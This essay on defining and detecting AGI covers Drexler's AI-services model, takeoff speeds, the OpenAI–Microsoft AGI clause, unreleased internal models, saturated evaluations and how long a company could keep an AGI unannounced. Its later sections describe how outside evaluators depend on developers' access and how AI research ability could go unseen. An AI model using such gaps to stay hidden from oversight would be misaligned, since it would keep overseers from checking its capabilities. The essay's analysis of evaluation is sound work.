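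Developers may also work around a weakness without removing it. Models often keep a whole project in their working memory because they can't store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" and argue that it fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. The workarounds have since improved. OpenAI describes a feature that lets Astra keep notes during a long coding job and search everything from earlier in the job, instead of repeatedly summarising it. Leading models now finish some software tasks that take people a week.

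A workaround counts as progress towards AGI if AGI is defined by what a system gets done. If AGI is defined by the underlying ability, AI could keep getting more useful for years without qualifying. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a reason to prefer the first definition. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. That seems right for someone answering questions in an afternoon, but the scientist would struggle to run a laboratory for a year.

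### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected developers to build many AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. A superhuman translator, for example, might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology and still do nothing but translate. Most writers had instead imagined superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals, which would improve itself until it surpassed people at everything.

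He argued that these services could bring about an intelligence explosion before anyone built a general agent:

1. AI will gradually automate human tasks.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and laying out chips.
3. None of these tasks requires an AI that can do everything, so specialised services can automate them one at a time.
4. As they do, AI research speeds up and produces better services, including a service that builds new services on request.
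5. The whole collection can then do any task, because it can build whatever service it lacks.

In his 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He thought a self-improving general agent would be harder to build than the services and would add little that people wanted.

Gwern had already argued against a related idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: that AI should only give answers and leave the actions to people. He thinks agents, which act on their own, will outcompete such tools commercially because a person who checks every step slows the work down. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the other team's human. Gwern also thinks agents will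 be more intelligent, since they can choose what to study and learn from the results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached a professional standard by learning from human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

This is a strong case against keeping a person in every loop, but it only partly answers Drexler, because the AI services he describes can include agents with limited jobs, such as a program that plays chess without human help.

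Ngo replied more directly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before there was a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also argued that many services would need the same basic faculties, so merging them would be more efficient. Once the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, it would be an ordinary AGI rather than a service in Drexler's sense.

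Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also expected services to come first. He thought integrated systems would gradually replace those services, given enough computing power and data, because a single network trained on a whole task had tended to beat a set of hand-designed parts.

These replies disputed how long the age of services would last, but the bigger surprise was that it began with general models. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still thought his overall account fit well, because people used the general models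 for particular, limited jobs.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* similarly criticizes the report for giving readers the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Commenters on the post discussed whether millions of copies of GPT-4 were many AIs or one. A critic of Drexler argued that they were closer to one, since they had the same memories and nearly the same values. The post's author replied that the copies didn't coordinate to pursue any long-term goal, and that each one just did the task it was given.

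Today's teams of AI agents divide up work much as Drexler described, with some agents writing, others checking and others monitoring. But the agents are usually copies of a few general models with different instructions, which is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected.

Drexler was right that AI could start to automate AI research without relying on a single agent that rewrites itself, but wrong that specialised skill would come before breadth. Models that could attempt almost anything arrived years before models that were superhuman at many tasks. A team can still outperform its best member by working in parallel and catching errors, though copies of one model share the same blind spots.

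Whether a collection of services counts as AGI depends on the definition. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires that machines can do every task, whether one machine does them all or a million machines do one each. The Metaculus question requires a single unified system. If Drexler had been entirely right, HLMI could have arrived while the Metaculus question stayed open.

### Is human level a stopping point?

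I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design better ones and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky add that the gap between an average person and a genius looks enormous to us but is small on a scale that includes mice and every possible machine. They therefore see no reason for an AI to slow down at the human level.

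Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. With many companies competing, he saw little reason for a sudden leap. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, compared with 23 years at 3% growth.

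Christiano's view implies that AI will change the world before AGI arrives, because the systems just short of AGI will be nearly as useful as AGI. It is easy to mistake this for a prediction that AI will take a long time.

A rough calculation shows how much the two sides' disagreement matters for dates. The AI Futures Project, in a definition that Todd quotes, calls an AI superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the best humans are three doublings above the median professional, superintelligence is six doublings above the best humans. If each doubling takes six months, AI needs 18 months to get from the median professional to the best humans and another three years to reach superintelligence. If AI research speeds itself up so that each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the first stage takes 13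 months and the second takes six months.

Under either assumption, AI passes through human level. If that takes three years, people would have time to notice an AGI and argue about it, but six months might not be enough.

AI has moved through the range of human ability at very different speeds in different fields. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and it took about ten more years before having a human partner made a computer play worse. In mathematics, AI went from winning Olympiad gold to solving Navier–Stokes in 14 months.

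AI may pass human level much more slowly where nobody can score its work. A model that learns by imitating people has no obvious reason to become much better than they are. AlphaGo needed to train on wins and losses to go further, and models that do mathematics can train on proofs that a computer checks. But it may take years to find out whether a model's advice on business strategy was good. Abilities like that could stay near human level for a long time, even while others improve quickly.

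So far, broad measures of AI's ability have mostly risen along steady trends, as Christiano would expect, though the trends have become steeper. The economy hasn't yet grown as he predicted. That could mean progress will be more sudden than he thought, or only that businesses are slow to use what AI can already do.

### When superintelligence could come before AGI

Definitions such as Competent AGI require AGI only to match ordinary people at most cognitive tasks. Any superintelligence could do that, so on these definitions AGI comes first, even if the gap is short.

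The order can reverse if the definition of AGI includes physical work. Suppose an AI surpasses the best humans at all desk work in 2029, but no robot can wire a house as well and as cheaply as an electrician until 2033. Superintelligence would then arrive four years before HLMI. The AI would probably shorten that gap by designing better robots, but building them would still take time.

AI could also be far beyond humans before it counts as AGI if the definition requires human level at everything. *A Definition of AGI* includes tests of keeping a musical beat and quickly drawing circles with a mouse. An AI that was far better than any scientist, lawyer or engineer, but slow with a mouse, would score just under 100% and not be an AGI, though the missing point would hardly matter. A zero for long-term memory would be more serious, and an AI with that weakness probably shouldn't be called superintelligent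 either.

Either reversal seems less likely than a long period in which AI is far beyond people at mathematics, programming and perhaps AI research, but still worse than good professionals at some ordinary jobs. Todd reports that Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, expects AI to stay extremely uneven in its abilities long after it has begun to transform society.

Some of AI's most consequential abilities could arrive during that period, and anyone who waits for AGI before preparing for them will start too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might come before AGI, including one that can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic and one that can attack power grids and financial systems. OpenAI already rates Astra's cybersecurity skills as "Critical" under its own safety framework, because the model can find and exploit previously unknown software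 flaws.

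## Who would announce AGI, and would they know in time?

Somebody would have to notice that an AI system had become an AGI before announcing it, and nobody has the authority to make others accept the announcement. No institution has a power to declare AGI like the World Health Organization's power to declare an international health emergency, and the AGI Society found that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

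A secret AGI is possible only under definitions that ignore release, as Competent AGI does and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contractual reason to care whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

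This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, which summarises reporting by The Information. That was about $800 million of the $4 billion in revenue OpenAI expected in 2024, and it would have been about $4 billion a year by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. But a disputed declaration would have endangered a $14 billion partnership.

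A 2023 agreement made it much harder to declare AGI early. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under it, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, and that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

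The profit test protected Microsoft, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. An AGI might earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply. The companies could also have disagreed about how much a new system could earn, since the test apparently didn't require OpenAI to have made the money already.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

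OpenAI could still gain from declaring AGI, but it now had to convince a panel of outsiders, and it had less to gain as 2030 approached. Microsoft mostly gained from delay, although a declaration would lift the limits on how much computing power it could use to develop AGI itself with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would recognise AGI.

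The companies dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison thinks this ends the AGI clause.

OpenAI can no longer cut its payments by declaring AGI, and Microsoft loses nothing under the contract by agreeing. That makes both companies slightly more believable when they talk about AGI, though OpenAI still benefits from the publicity. The change also removed the panel, so nobody had a contractual duty to check when OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun.

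### Models that the public can't use

OpenAI had a better model than GPT-6 Astra before it released Astra. It began training that model on 28 August, released Astra on 3 September, and had the internal model's Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, calls the internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as "not available to the public".

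Outsiders also couldn't use AI on the same scale as its developers. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 copies of the internal model working at once and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Even a released model may have abilities that only its developer has enough computing power to discover.

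Anthropic also has unreleased models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes four that METR listed in its November assessment. Anthropic trained one in 2022 and the others between July and October 2026. The newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 174.5 for the released Claude Opus 5.5. If a point on Anthropic's version means about the same as a point on Epoch's, the difference is two to four months of progress, depending on whether one uses the recent pace or the older one.

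Several dated cases give an idea of how far behind outsiders are.

| Inside the company | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, 5 September | OpenAI publishes it, 8 September | 3 days |
| OpenAI starts training the model behind the proof, 28 August | OpenAI reveals that the model exists, 8 September | 11 days |
| METR records its observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, 23 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 47 days |
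| Anthropic has models that may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, 15 July | METR says so publicly, 5 November | 113 days |

The Mythos case is the only one here that measures the wait for a release. That wait was at least 47 days, because the model existed before METR (2026) finished examining it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 47 days ahead would have a horizon about a third longer, or 54 hours instead of 40, and a model 113 days ahead would have a horizon roughly twice as long. On this evidence, the companies' unreleased models are better than their public ones, but not vastly better.

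There are two reasons not to rely on that too heavily. We know about these cases because the companies let somebody publish them, so the longest-kept secrets would be missing. And the same delay hides more progress when AI is improving faster. If AI went from the level of the best humans to superintelligence in six months, 47 days would be a quarter of that time and 113 days nearly two-thirds.

### Slow and saturated tests

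A company's own staff might not know that they had built an AGI. By August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), this was because the company's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements.

Outsiders have the same trouble. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. For about six months, between METR's warning in May and its update in November, the best-known measure of AI progress didn't work properly for the most capable models. Even after the update, Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

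Evaluation itself takes weeks. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and also used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. Its verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.2, was that full automation of AI research was unlikely but uncertain. An evaluator looking at an AGI might well reach a similarly hedged conclusion.

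Checking a company's own safety argument can take longer still. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Some abilities appear only once somebody finds a better way to use a model, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also updated its coding harness when it launched Astra, and reports that Astra and the updated harness together made computer tasks 1.9 times as fast. If a model needs only better software around it to become an AGI, it could be in public use for months before anyone recognises what it can do.

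### "Whooshing by"

In December 2025, Sam Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI had already arrived. He said the field had never defined AGI properly and proposed agreeing that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He added, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," and described a "fuzzy period" in which more and more people think AGI exists.

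When the head of OpenAI said that AGI had been built, the company's agreement with Microsoft still included an expert panel to decide that question, but the procedure had not been used. His remark was evidently not a formal declaration, and in February 2026 the companies confirmed that their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it had not changed.

Altman wanted to talk about superintelligence instead, and suggested defining it as a system that would do a better job as American president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one assisted by AI. A system would meet this definition only if putting a person in charge made the results worse. This is harder to test than most definitions of AGI, because no country is going to make an AI president to find out. The standard also rises as AI improves, because the people used for comparison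 have better AI to help them.

Altman may be right that AGI is no longer a useful milestone, but dropping it also suits companies that promised AGI, because they can say they delivered it without passing a test and then raise money for the next goal. After several disputed announcements, people might reasonably ignore a later one that was true.

### Ways to settle the question

The timings below are estimates based on the cases above and on how each method works.

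| Method | How late the verdict could be | Who could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Days or weeks after testers get the system, but years if the tests demand something inessential | Developers who train for the tests; designers who choose the tasks |
| Expert panels | Months or years, while members come to agree | Whoever picks the members; members with a public position to defend |
| Forecasting questions | As late as the developer chooses to publish the evidence | The developer; the people who write and settle the question |
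| Evaluators inside companies | Weeks to about four months | The company, by restricting access or publication; evaluators who want to be invited back |

Fixed tests can also lead people to announce AGI too early. If people had agreed to recognise AGI at some ECI score that the two leading models of November 2026 reached, they would have announced it just as Hong found that both models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Tests that include a robot could instead lead people to recognise AGI too late.

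A panel can weigh evidence that no single test covers, but it needs access to the system. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned would have started work only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have caught a premature claim but not an AGI that OpenAI hadn't announced. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't need a declaration, but most of its members presumably rely on public information.

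Forecasting questions have clear rules that make them easy to settle, but the answer sometimes depends on a public announcement or on Nick Bostrom's opinion rather than on whether AGI has arrived.

Evaluators with access inside companies are the only outsiders likely to see an unreleased AGI. For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. However, Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of the Mythos evaluations before METR signed off on them.

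METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how much such work depends on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let officials see evidence the company won't publish.

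Even so, inside evaluators seem like the best of these options for detecting AGI early. They would need a definition of AGI, since METR has so far assessed risks and the speed of research rather than whether a company has it.

### How long could an AGI stay hidden?

A very capable AI might be hard to keep secret. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, and it wanted people to know how fast progress was. Companies competing for staff and investors will usually want to show off a result like that.

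Rumours also spread between companies. OpenAI started its effort after hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of a related, non-prize problem about the Euler equations. News of a secret AGI might leak as quickly and as inaccurately.

Outsiders can also watch for the effects of a sudden leap in AI ability, which should eventually show up in revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8× in early 2026. These figures are hard to interpret, though. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about 10× a year, becoming a larger part of the total. In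 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for a similar acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity.

METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields partly because nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people had used for three months, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that only its developer could use.

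AI research is the ability a company could hide most easily. Publishing a theorem helps a company's reputation, but a better training method is worth more if competitors don't know it, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. A company could use an AGI to design its next models and sell only weaker ones, and outsiders might see only unusually good releases a few months later.

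A company probably couldn't keep an AGI secret for years. Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, and a company with costs like that needs to sell competitive products while its rivals improve theirs. But an AGI could plausibly go unannounced for several months, especially if its makers were unsure whether it was AGI.
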